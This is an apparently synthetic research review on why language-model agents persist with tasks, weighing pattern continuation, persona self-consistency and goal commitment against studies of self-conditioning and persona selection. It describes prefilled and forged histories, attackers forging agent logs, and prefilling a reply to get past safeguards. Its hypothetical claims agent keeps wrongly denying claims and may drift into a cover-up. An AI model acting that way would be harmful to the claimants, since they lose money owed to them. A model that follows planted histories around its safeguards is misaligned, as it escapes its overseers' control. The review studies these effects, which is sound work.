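# Why language-model agents stay on task: pattern continuation, learned self-consistency or adopted goals

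## What it means for a language-model agent to stay on task

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and one task can take hundreds of actions. An agent that has begun a task usually carries on with it, which is what its users want most of the time. But agents also carry on with methods that have stopped working and with tasks that have turned out to do harm, and researchers disagree about why.

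Suppose an insurance company gives an agent a queue of water-damage claims and tells it to decide each one under the policy. On the first claim, the agent assumes the policy's thirty-day reporting limit runs from the day of the damage, and over five steps it denies several claims as late. At step six it looks up the full clause and finds that the thirty days run from the day the customer discovered the damage, so it has been denying valid claims. The claim at step seven concerns a slow leak behind a wall, which the customer reported within a week of finding it but four months after it began. Will the agent count from the day of the damage again, and why?

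### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, messages about permissions and the local computer, and then the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the tool's output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

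Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. Even when a user changes the agent's permissions partway through, where possible Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the old one in place. The record of what the agent has done therefore grows with every step, while the instructions at the top stay the same length.

*PACT* (2026), a work on training agents to use tools, gives the loop a compact notation. The user's prompt is x. At step t the model writes some reasoning uₜ and a tool call aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ. A whole run, or trajectory, ending in an answer y is then

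τ = (u₁, a₁, o₁, u₂, …, u_T, a_T, o_T, y).

The history before step seven consists of x and everything up to o₆. For the claims agent, that is the company's instructions, the claims so far, the denials and, near the end, the clause that shows the denials were wrong.

During a long run, the history can outgrow what a model can take in at once. When it passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the conversation, which Bolin calls compaction. Whether the agent still has the clause from step six then depends on how well the history was condensed.

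### Nothing carries over except the text

The model itself keeps nothing between one pass of the loop and the next. Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning the developer sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". Both companies offer to store conversations on their servers so that developers don't have to resend them, but the stored text still has to go into the model, and OpenAI bills all of it as input each time.

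Training sets the model's parameters, which do not change during a run. What the model computes at each step depends on those parameters and on the tokens in its context, which are the word fragments it reads and writes. If an experimenter typed out the same tokens, the model would be in the same state and would give each possible next action the same probability. Only the random draw among those actions could differ. Providers do save computations from earlier calls to avoid repeating the work, but those computations also result from the tokens, and a provider can reuse them only where the start of the prompt matches exactly.

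Two histories that look alike on a screen may not contain the same tokens. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that their testing software had inserted formatting tags into some messages, visible only in the raw requests. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and its answers about authorship changed substantially once the researchers removed them.

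A human claims handler who has wrongly denied five claims remembers doing it, and may feel bad about it, even if someone shreds the file. A model's only record of its denials is the file. This difference affects every comparison between agents and people who cannot abandon a project.

### What happens to written reasoning

Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer or act. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) reports that models write hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per turn, and that a session with several turns now contains more reasoning than answers. Products differ in whether they let the model reread this reasoning.

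Anthropic's *Thinking* treats a whole run of tool calls as a single turn, during which the model keeps its reasoning. When the user sends a new message, recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older ones lose it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide centered on GPT-5.5, similarly says that the system discards reasoning between steps of a conversation, but recommends that developers pass it back during consecutive tool calls. Some OpenAI models now have a setting that keeps reasoning from every turn. According to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps earlier reasoning only where tools are in use.

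In *PACT*'s notation, discarding the reasoning changes (x, u₁, a₁, o₁, …) to (x, a₁, o₁, …), which keeps the actions and their results. Suppose the claims agent concluded at step six, in its reasoning alone, that its earlier denials were wrong, and a supervisor then sent a message asking how the queue was going. If the model drops old reasoning when a new user message arrives, the agent would lose that conclusion. It would begin step seven with a string of denials and a policy clause, and would have to notice the conflict between them again.

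The evidence is mixed on how much keeping earlier reasoning in context improves performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that doing so raised reasoning models' scores by about 2 to 5% on a test of multi-turn tool use, and *DeepTool* (2026) reports gains on all seven of its benchmarks. But in conversational tasks such as persuasion and emotional support, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* reports that keeping earlier reasoning lowered a Qwen model's average results on three tasks out of four. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measures the benefits of writing reasoning and of rereading it separately, and finds that writing helps a lot and rereading helps less. It also finds that a model writes much less new reasoning when its old reasoning is in view, about 3,600 characters per turn instead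 of 8,300 for Qwen3-8B. The model might be building on settled conclusions or re-examining them less, and we cannot determine which from benchmark scores.

### Stages of training

Developers train an agent's model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that the model never encounters the consequences of its own outputs during this stage, so it has no incentive to represent them. Some researchers describe a base model as a simulator, a system that can produce any character in its training data without being any particular one.

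An instruction-tuned model is one that developers have trained further to answer requests. They train it on example conversations and usually also teach it to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. Most of this training concerns a single role, the helpful assistant. This role becomes the model's default persona, meaning the character whose behaviour it produces by default.

An agent-trained model has then practised tasks that take many steps. Developers let it work through a task with real or simulated tools, score the trajectory, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *PACT* writes the score as R(x, τ), which depends on the final outcome and, where the data allow, the use of tools along the way. Training can thus reward an agent at the end for persisting through several failures, which no earlier stage rewards so directly. Commercial agents run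 on models that have been through all these stages. Researchers who want to know what a given stage contributed also need the intermediate versions, which few developers release.

### Prefilled histories

A model has no past apart from the text, so an experimenter can write its past. A prefilled history is one written by the experimenter or another model and given to the agent as its own. Developers also use "prefill" more narrowly to mean the opening words of an answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic's models after the 4.5 generation don't support prefill in this narrow sense, but they still accept earlier assistant messages that the developer made up, so experimenters can still give them a prefilled history.

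Giving a model an altered or borrowed history lets researchers study situations that would seldom arise on their own, such as a fraud already under way, which few agents would start themselves. Wang and colleagues tampered with histories at different points: inside the reasoning, in roughly the first 25 words of an answer, and by fabricating a complete earlier turn. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-4o mini take over runs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and vice versa. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave newer models thirty steps of simulated stock trading in which a weaker model had strayed from its instructions. In another of their tests, a model traded for profit for fifteen steps, and the researchers then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal, so the history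 showed the model's own actions under a goal it had not been given when it took them.

Some experiments only describe past actions to the model. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, lists three earlier actions in the user's message and asks the model to choose the next one. The earlier actions don't appear in the model's own turns, which may matter when comparing results.

Mixed histories also occur outside laboratories. Rodríguez Salgado lists several ways an agent may inherit someone else's actions, including a faulty planning component, a second model with weaker safety training, and an attacker who forges part of the log. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* mentions a more ordinary way, which is that software that routes requests can switch models mid-conversation.

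Text is on-policy if the model produced it and off-policy if it was inserted. A stateless model behaves identically when given identical tokens, but inserted tokens are rarely the ones it would have chosen, and it can respond to the difference. G. and Lindsey measured this using entropy, the spread of a model's probabilities over possible next tokens, which is low when the model is confident. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same twenty prompts from itself and from four other models. It was markedly more confident when reading its own answers, while the base version of the same model showed no such gap.

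G. and Lindsey could follow the effect through the training of OLMo-3, an open model, because its developers released intermediate versions. The effect was essentially absent from the base model. It appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's part of the dialogue. Training on preferences extended it to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards widened it again. The experiments used simple prompts and did not test agents, whose own words alternate with long stretches of tool output. Still, a trained model that continues a planted history is in a somewhat unfamiliar condition, so its behavior there is imperfect evidence of what it would do after a history it wrote itself.

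The newest Claude models present a further obstacle because Anthropic ties each saved piece of reasoning to the exact instructions and messages that came before it. If an experimenter edits an earlier message, the reasoning after that point fails a check, and the interface either refuses the request or drops the reasoning. Researchers can still insert made-up actions into these models' histories, but not the reasoning that would naturally have gone with them.

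### Perseverance, failure and harm

People use "persistence" for behaviours that call for different responses. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error and tries another repair is persevering usefully, because its aim is sound and its approach may work. If it tries the same repair again after eight identical errors, it is continuing a failing approach. The user still wants the program fixed, but the agent would do better to try something else or report that it is stuck.

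When a task has turned harmful, the method may still be working perfectly. In one of Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, the earlier actions are those of a student who has bought a leaked exam paper and planned revision around it. The model can keep using the paper quietly, share answers with friends, tell the instructor, or set the paper aside and ask for a ruling. Greater skill at the task doesn't help here and could make matters worse.

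The claims agent is both failing at its task and doing harm. The company's stated goal is to decide claims under the policy, and the agent's rule serves that goal poorly. The rule also keeps money from people who are owed it. If the company had secretly wanted wrongful denials, the rule would count as a success, but it would still do harm.

"Staying on task" can also mean either continuing the same activity or continuing to pursue the assigned goal. Menon and colleagues study goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it was given, and they warn that an agent may mistake a step towards its goal for the goal itself. Their example is a literature review done as part of a research project. An agent that only kept reviewing papers would be consistent in its activity but would have abandoned its task. The claims agent that keeps denying late claims after step six does much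 the same.

### Three explanations

Pattern continuation is the view that the agent chooses its next action because that action resembles what is already in its history, regardless of the task's purpose. One form is self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier outputs, including errors, make similar outputs more likely.

According to the learned self-consistency explanation, training has disposed the model to act in line with what it has said or done, or how it has been presented. On this view, the agent stays on task because doing so fits the persona it has been producing.

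Goal commitment would mean that the agent has adopted the task's goal and chooses its actions to achieve it. If one approach failed, the agent would try another, and it would give up the goal only after achieving it, finding it impossible or having it withdrawn.

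## The view that agents continue the pattern in their own history

The documents that a base model learns to predict tend to be consistent. If a pupil's first four answers on a worksheet contain careless mistakes, the fifth probably does too. To predict such documents well, the model has to infer from the text so far what kind of document it is.

An agent's history is also text for the model to continue. On the pattern-continuation view, the claims agent at step seven is reading a file in which a handler denied one late claim after another, and it produces what would probably come next in such a file. The company's instructions are evidence about what kind of file this is, but they have no special authority. The view is attractive because it assumes little beyond the training to predict text that every language model has had. If that training is enough to explain why agents carry on, there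 is no need to suppose that they also have goals or a character to maintain.

### The history as evidence

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without a change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model does this by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share, just as during training it had to infer what a document was about. They trained networks on a small artificial dataset in which each document had such a concept, and these networks could learn from examples in context.

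The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let c stand for a hidden process that could have written the history, such as a careful claims handler or a careless one. Then

P(next step | history) = Σ P(next step | c) × P(c | history),

where the sum runs over all the candidate processes. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives the same expression as an integral. Since the model's own output joins its context, that output becomes evidence about which process is at work.

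Suppose the odds that a careless process is writing the file start at 1 to 99, and a careless process is five times as likely as a careful one to produce a careless step. Each careless step then multiplies the odds by five. The odds are 125 to 99 after three careless steps, a probability of about 56%, and 3,125 to 99 after five, or about 97%.

Predicting the next step also requires the error rates themselves. If the careless process errs half the time and the careful one a tenth of the time, the chance that the next step is careless starts at about 10%, rises to 32% after three careless steps and reaches 49% after five. Good steps are weaker evidence because both processes often produce them. After five careless steps, it would take six good ones in a row to bring the probability of the careless process back below one half.

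Training can make the careless process less likely initially, but a long enough history of careless steps can still outweigh that training. With starting odds of 1 to 9,999, five careless steps raise the process's probability to only 24%, but a sixth raises it to 61%. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained models to suppress a behaviour and similarly found that it returned when they put enough examples of it in the prompt. Their Bayesian formula accurately predicted when this would happen.

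Real models follow this arithmetic only roughly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that Bayesian learners must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If such a learner generates more data itself and updates on them, its predictions should not change on average. The models violated this property, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

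An exact Bayesian agent in the worked example would become more careless in runs that began badly and more careful in runs that began well, but the same property would keep its average error rate across runs at about 10%. If agents make more errors on average as they go along, something else must be contributing.

### Circuits that copy

Attention heads are the components of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the one it is processing. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the pair makes B more likely when A appears again. The first head adds to each token some information about the token before it. When A reappears, the second head, called the induction head, uses this information to find B and raise its probability.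 This works for any A and B, even in a random sequence.

In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, such as induction heads forming at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improved. They suggested that large models use a looser version of the rule, in which the current item only has to resemble the earlier one. The claims agent would need this looser version because no two claims have the same wording.

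Later tests found a smaller role for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Learning from examples depended most on a different group, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples illustrate. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random ones, as long as the function-vector heads stayed intact.

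In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model without giving it credit for predicting tokens that it could have copied from earlier in the text. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%, but on 34 tasks that required more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for a normally trained model. Copying a sequence and inferring the kind of task therefore seem to be largely separate abilities, and an agent could use either to continue the pattern in its history.

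In very small agents, literal copying is easy to observe. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely a model was to make a particular tool call before and after it had seen that call fail. The change in log-probability has two parts:

total change = effect of the call's text + effect of marking it as failed.

Gumaan isolated the first part by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Across six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the probability of choosing the failed call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure, and the text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed most of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then had the same context that had produced the call. So an agent can also repeat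 itself when its history contains nothing to copy. Within each model family the larger model copied less, and Gumaan tested no model near the size of a commercial agent.

### The running-sum experiment

The best-known evidence for self-conditioning comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They designed a long task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failures would be in execution. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn it got a word, looked up the number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

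If a model gets each step right with constant probability p, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of a run without errors falls to s = 0.5 after about H = 69 steps. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no errors. A constant error rate could produce that result only if the model got at least one turn in 22 wrong from the start.

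The models became less accurate as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just the result of an early mistake making every later total wrong.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes, the growing length of the context and the errors in it. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. But with the history at the same length, accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is what the pattern view predicts.

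Larger models handled long tasks better but were no better at handling errors in their history. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but all three got worse as the researchers added errors to it. If self-conditioning were simply a sign of weak ability, larger models should have shown less of it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a context, including one full of mistakes.

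Showing the model only its most recent turns improved performance, but this works only on tasks where the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking used up the context window and accuracy then collapsed.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of those on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They acknowledge that judging individual steps on these benchmarks is subjective. An agent can also make repeated errors because the task is hard, without the earlier errors causing the later ones.

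### A corrupted counter

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used an even simpler running total. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one as it went. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval took one of the model's own lines, from step 100 or soon after, and raised its counter by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps.

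This effect differs from the one in the running-sum experiment. The model took the current count from its history and kept adding one correctly, so it made no further errors under the scoring rule that Sinha and colleagues used. Serval notes that several mechanisms would produce this behaviour, including a simple rule of adding one to the previous value. Serval also notes that the task had told the model to carry the value forward, so a careful person might have done the same.

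Another of Serval's experiments shows the role of the history more clearly. A block of irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. Adding an exact reminder of the count each time prevented errors in all 20 runs, while neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable: of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the correct count and only four recovered and stayed correct to the end. The model often followed the series of false counts in its own lines rather than the one correct reminder, as the Bayesian arithmetic would suggest.

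### Failed actions in a household simulation

Neither of these artificial tasks involves an agent trying to get anything done. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, where an agent has to find and move objects around a house. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, and in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and the resulting error messages made up at least 40% of the history. But harder tasks produce both more errors and more failed runs, so this comparison can't show that errors in the history lowered the success rate.

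The team therefore paused runs a quarter of the way or halfway through and inserted failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged. In matched runs, they inserted the same number of neutral turns of the same length. The agent had the same number of actions left in every case.

| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Change in success after failed turns (percentage points) | Change after neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
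|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Halfway | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | One quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Halfway | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | One quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Halfway | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Failed turns always did more harm than neutral ones, so their content matters. But the extra harm is small, and neutral text would have caused about two-thirds of the harm from three failed turns. The extra harm also does not clearly grow with the number of failures, as it should if each one were further evidence of an incompetent process. Three insertions may be too few to reveal such a trend.

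Deleting the latest failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. These figures are harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the history, and because the runs with two failures to delete were a different set from those with one.

*The Cost of Failure* also describes a training method meant to keep failures out of the history. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a run only by its outcome. Wang, An and colleagues also computed the share of tool calls that the environment could execute. They compared each run with other attempts at the same task on both measures, and combined the results:

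training signal = (1 − λ) × relative task success + λ × relative share of valid calls.

Here λ sets the weight given to valid calls. The method improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and environment, and cut the share of error text by 26.5 to 67.7% compared with outcome-only training. For Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, success rose from 31.2% to 41.2%. Accuracy rose most in the settings where error text fell most. That fits the idea that cleaner histories help, but an agent that makes fewer invalid calls would also do better because it wastes fewer actions.

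### Repeating errors and persisting in a task

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still object that it isn't about staying on task. An agent that makes another arithmetic mistake is not persisting in anything. Staying on task can mean working through obstacles and changing methods, which looks like the opposite of repeating past behavior.

Errors are easy to count, but other kinds of behaviour carry over too. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a model's refusals and its flattering agreement with users tended to recur in later turns, even when the researchers held the question fixed and changed only what had come before. Made-up facts carried over much less. Other researchers have proposed pattern-matching as an explanation of goal drift, and a history of harmful acts might encourage further ones in the same way.

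But continuing a pattern may also pull an agent away from its task. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model playing a controller answered "Roger" three times in a row, with one bare acknowledgement making another more likely, and failed to hand an aircraft over to the next facility. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with those of the real controller, it made the handover correctly. Changing the replies had this effect only under an over-detailed set of instructions. With lighter instructions, the two histories gave indistinguishable results.

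A defender of this view can describe the pattern more abstractly. A good engineer's log shows one repair after another until the tests pass, and a model that continued this pattern would change its methods but keep its aim. This is a fair reply, and function-vector heads suggest that models represent tasks at something like this level. However, describing the pattern this abstractly makes the view much harder to test, because if "the pattern" can mean whatever a competent person pursuing the goal would do next, an agent continuing it would behave the same way as an agent that has the goal.

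The literal version is easier to test, and it fails for stronger models. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 unfinished planning tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value. When they rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of remaining entries that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%. If the models were copying what they saw in the history, this change should have raised the share. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% with an uninformative note.

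The models may have used the history as a list of finished work, and so left alone an entry that seemed done. Pakhomov and colleagues can't rule out that the note worked better partly because it came as a user's message. But in a second experiment they changed only a message reporting the result of a database update. Replacing a report of failure with a report of success lowered the rate of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the update had not gone through, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had. These models rely heavily on their histories for information about the state of the world, which an agent pursuing a goal would also need. The result is still consistent with the broader Bayesian version of the view, since a process that has recorded a step as done would normally move on to the next one.

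### What thinking mode changes

Sinha and colleagues also ran the running-sum task on Qwen3 models in thinking mode, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Since many current agents reason before they act, this result is the most serious challenge to the view.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Or the models may have been unaffected by earlier turns because the software removed their old reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

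If reinforcement learning is what protects thinking models from self-conditioning, the protection should extend to any agent with similar training. If it comes from discarding old reasoning, it may not extend to agents that keep their reasoning through a run of tool calls, as many now do. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps and kept them in the history still self-conditioned, but they also weren't thinking models like Qwen3, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would keep a thinking model's old reasoning in the history and vary how much of it is wrong.

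Other experiments show that thinking does not always help when the model has to engage with flawed material. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. Performance typically fell by 10 to 20%. After a single wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% on one set of competition problems, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points on any set. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their performance. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were also more similar in structure to that draft than solutions written from scratch were.

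This setting differs from an agent's own history because other models wrote these drafts and the instructions directed attention to them. But the result shows that a model can identify a draft as wrong and still follow its structure.

Reasoning can also accumulate errors. *FoE* (2026) traces how models reuse a wrong value or assumption from early in a chain of reasoning, and finds that apparent corrections often change the wording but keep the mistake. However, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that thinking models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on tasks that reward long step-by-step work. On a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns, the ordinary models recover more often.

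The pattern view therefore still explains well how models behave when they act without reasoning. When agents do reason, whether they catch an earlier mistake depends largely on whether they can work out the answer again from reliable information. In the running-sum task they could, because the words and the dictionary were always in the context. The claims agent could do the same at step seven by reading the clause and calculating the deadline from the day the customer found the leak. But if compaction had removed the clause and kept the denials, those denials would be the agent's best evidence of what the policy requires, and thinking harder about them would not reveal the mistake.

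## The view that agents have learned to stay in character

On the character view, an agent carries on with a task because it is producing a character who would carry on, and because stopping would be out of character or inconsistent with the story so far. A stranger who read the claims agent's file up to step six could guess the next step by counting the denials, or by asking what sort of handler wrote the file and what that handler would do on discovering the mistake. The character view takes the second approach.

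This view has a lot in common with the Bayesian account of pattern continuation, in which a model infers from its history what hidden process is producing that history. Here the hidden process is a character, whose traits also apply to situations that the history doesn't contain. Later training can make one character far more likely than the others, and may also reward consistency directly.

### Simulators and role play

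*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) begins with a simple way to turn a language model into a chatbot. The developer writes a short description of a helpful assistant, adds some sample dialogue and lets the model continue the text. The most plausible continuation is whatever someone fitting that description would say. As the conversation grows, it adds to the description and can override it, so the role may change without anyone intending it.

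Shanahan and colleagues draw on a 2022 essay by the online writer Janus to distinguish a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the model plus the procedure that picks tokens from its predictions, and the simulacra are the characters in the resulting text. A character can act as if it has goals, but the simulator has none and would just as readily produce a character with the opposite goals. So when an agent perseveres with a project, only the character wants the project finished.

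The model may not have settled on one character. If someone asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it gives answers that fit its earlier ones, rather than picking an object and sticking to it as a person would. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. As Shanahan and colleagues note, a model could avoid this by recording its choice in hidden reasoning. If the claims agent has recorded no decision about its earlier denials, repeated runs of step seven might sometimes produce a handler who reopens them and sometimes one who issues another denial, both consistent with the file.

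### How training selects a persona

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and thought the picture might break down after reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that much of it survives. According to the persona selection model, a base model has learned a distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant, the character whose replies the model writes. Each training example pairs an input with an approved reply. It makes versions of the Assistant who would have given that reply more likely, and the others less likely. The text of a particular run then narrows the distribution further. In symbols,

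P(persona | training, history) ∝ P(history | persona) × P(persona | training),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

This would explain why training on one thing can change apparently unrelated behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. Another model learned to use archaic bird names and then put the number of US states at 38. Someone who used those names might well be living in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly harmful, since writing such code on request reveals little about the writer.

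The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. In one test, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a dice problem or a harmful programming task, and broke off just before giving the result. The model completed the user's sentence with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. It showed the same bias across many versions of the test, while its base model usually gave each side about an even chance. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes. But the trained model could also have preferences of its own, or have learned to tell stories that turn out the way the Assistant would prefer.

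Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains. Networks can learn to play Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human character to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. They expect one in language models mainly because developers train for conduct that a human-like character could plausibly show, and a model can easily produce that conduct by reusing a character it already has. This reason may weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning on tasks unlike anything people do.

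### Coherent stories and rewarded consistency

A base model already has narrative coherence: its continuations fit the story so far, because the documents it learned from tend to be consistent. Marks and colleagues mention that people sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing the start of its reply themselves, as a friendly agreement. Helping is then the natural way to finish the reply.

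But coherence is a property of the whole story, and characters in stories often change. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model is writing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, even though the assistant never planned to. If the claims agent were a character in a novel, finding the clause at step six could make it turn back or start a cover-up. In an office log, the entries might go on as before. So to predict step seven from narrative coherence, we also need to know what kind of document the model treats the file as.

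Learned self-consistency would have to come from later training, where several signals could reward it. Example conversations usually show an assistant with the same manner and views throughout. People who compare answers will probably mark down a reply that contradicts the one before it. Some developers also do character training. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this as building a stable persona into a model's parameters, and as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

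Training that scores agents at the end of a run can reward them for persisting through setbacks, but it also penalises them for keeping to a bad plan. It would therefore encourage agents to stick to their plans if early plans are usually sound, and to revise them if early mistakes are common. This argument is based on incentives, and measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment that varied the share of training tasks with early mistakes.

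G. and Lindsey found that a model becomes more confident when reading its own answers, but only after instruction tuning, so later training does change how a model treats its own words. But greater confidence is not a preference for agreeing with oneself, and trained models can be very inconsistent. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed its answer.

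### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Researchers have also looked for characters in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Many traits seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. Researchers can measure how far the activations lie along such a direction, or shift them along it and see what changes.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles. They generated 1,200 answers for each role, kept those in which the model took on the role, and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the average for the fully played roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Consultants and analysts lie towards one end, near the default Assistant, and ghosts and bards lie towards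 the other. In all three models, the roles differed from one another mainly along roughly this direction.

Later training doesn't seem to have created the axis. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves in the words of therapists or consultants. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to read from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned ones. Both results fit the idea that later training selects from characters the model had already learned.

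To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues stopped a model's activity from falling below a set level along it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, τ is the minimum, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along v. If that value is already above τ, nothing changes. The researchers used prompts that assigned a harmful persona. Without the intervention, these prompts drew harmful replies between 65% and 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, enforcing the minimum reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

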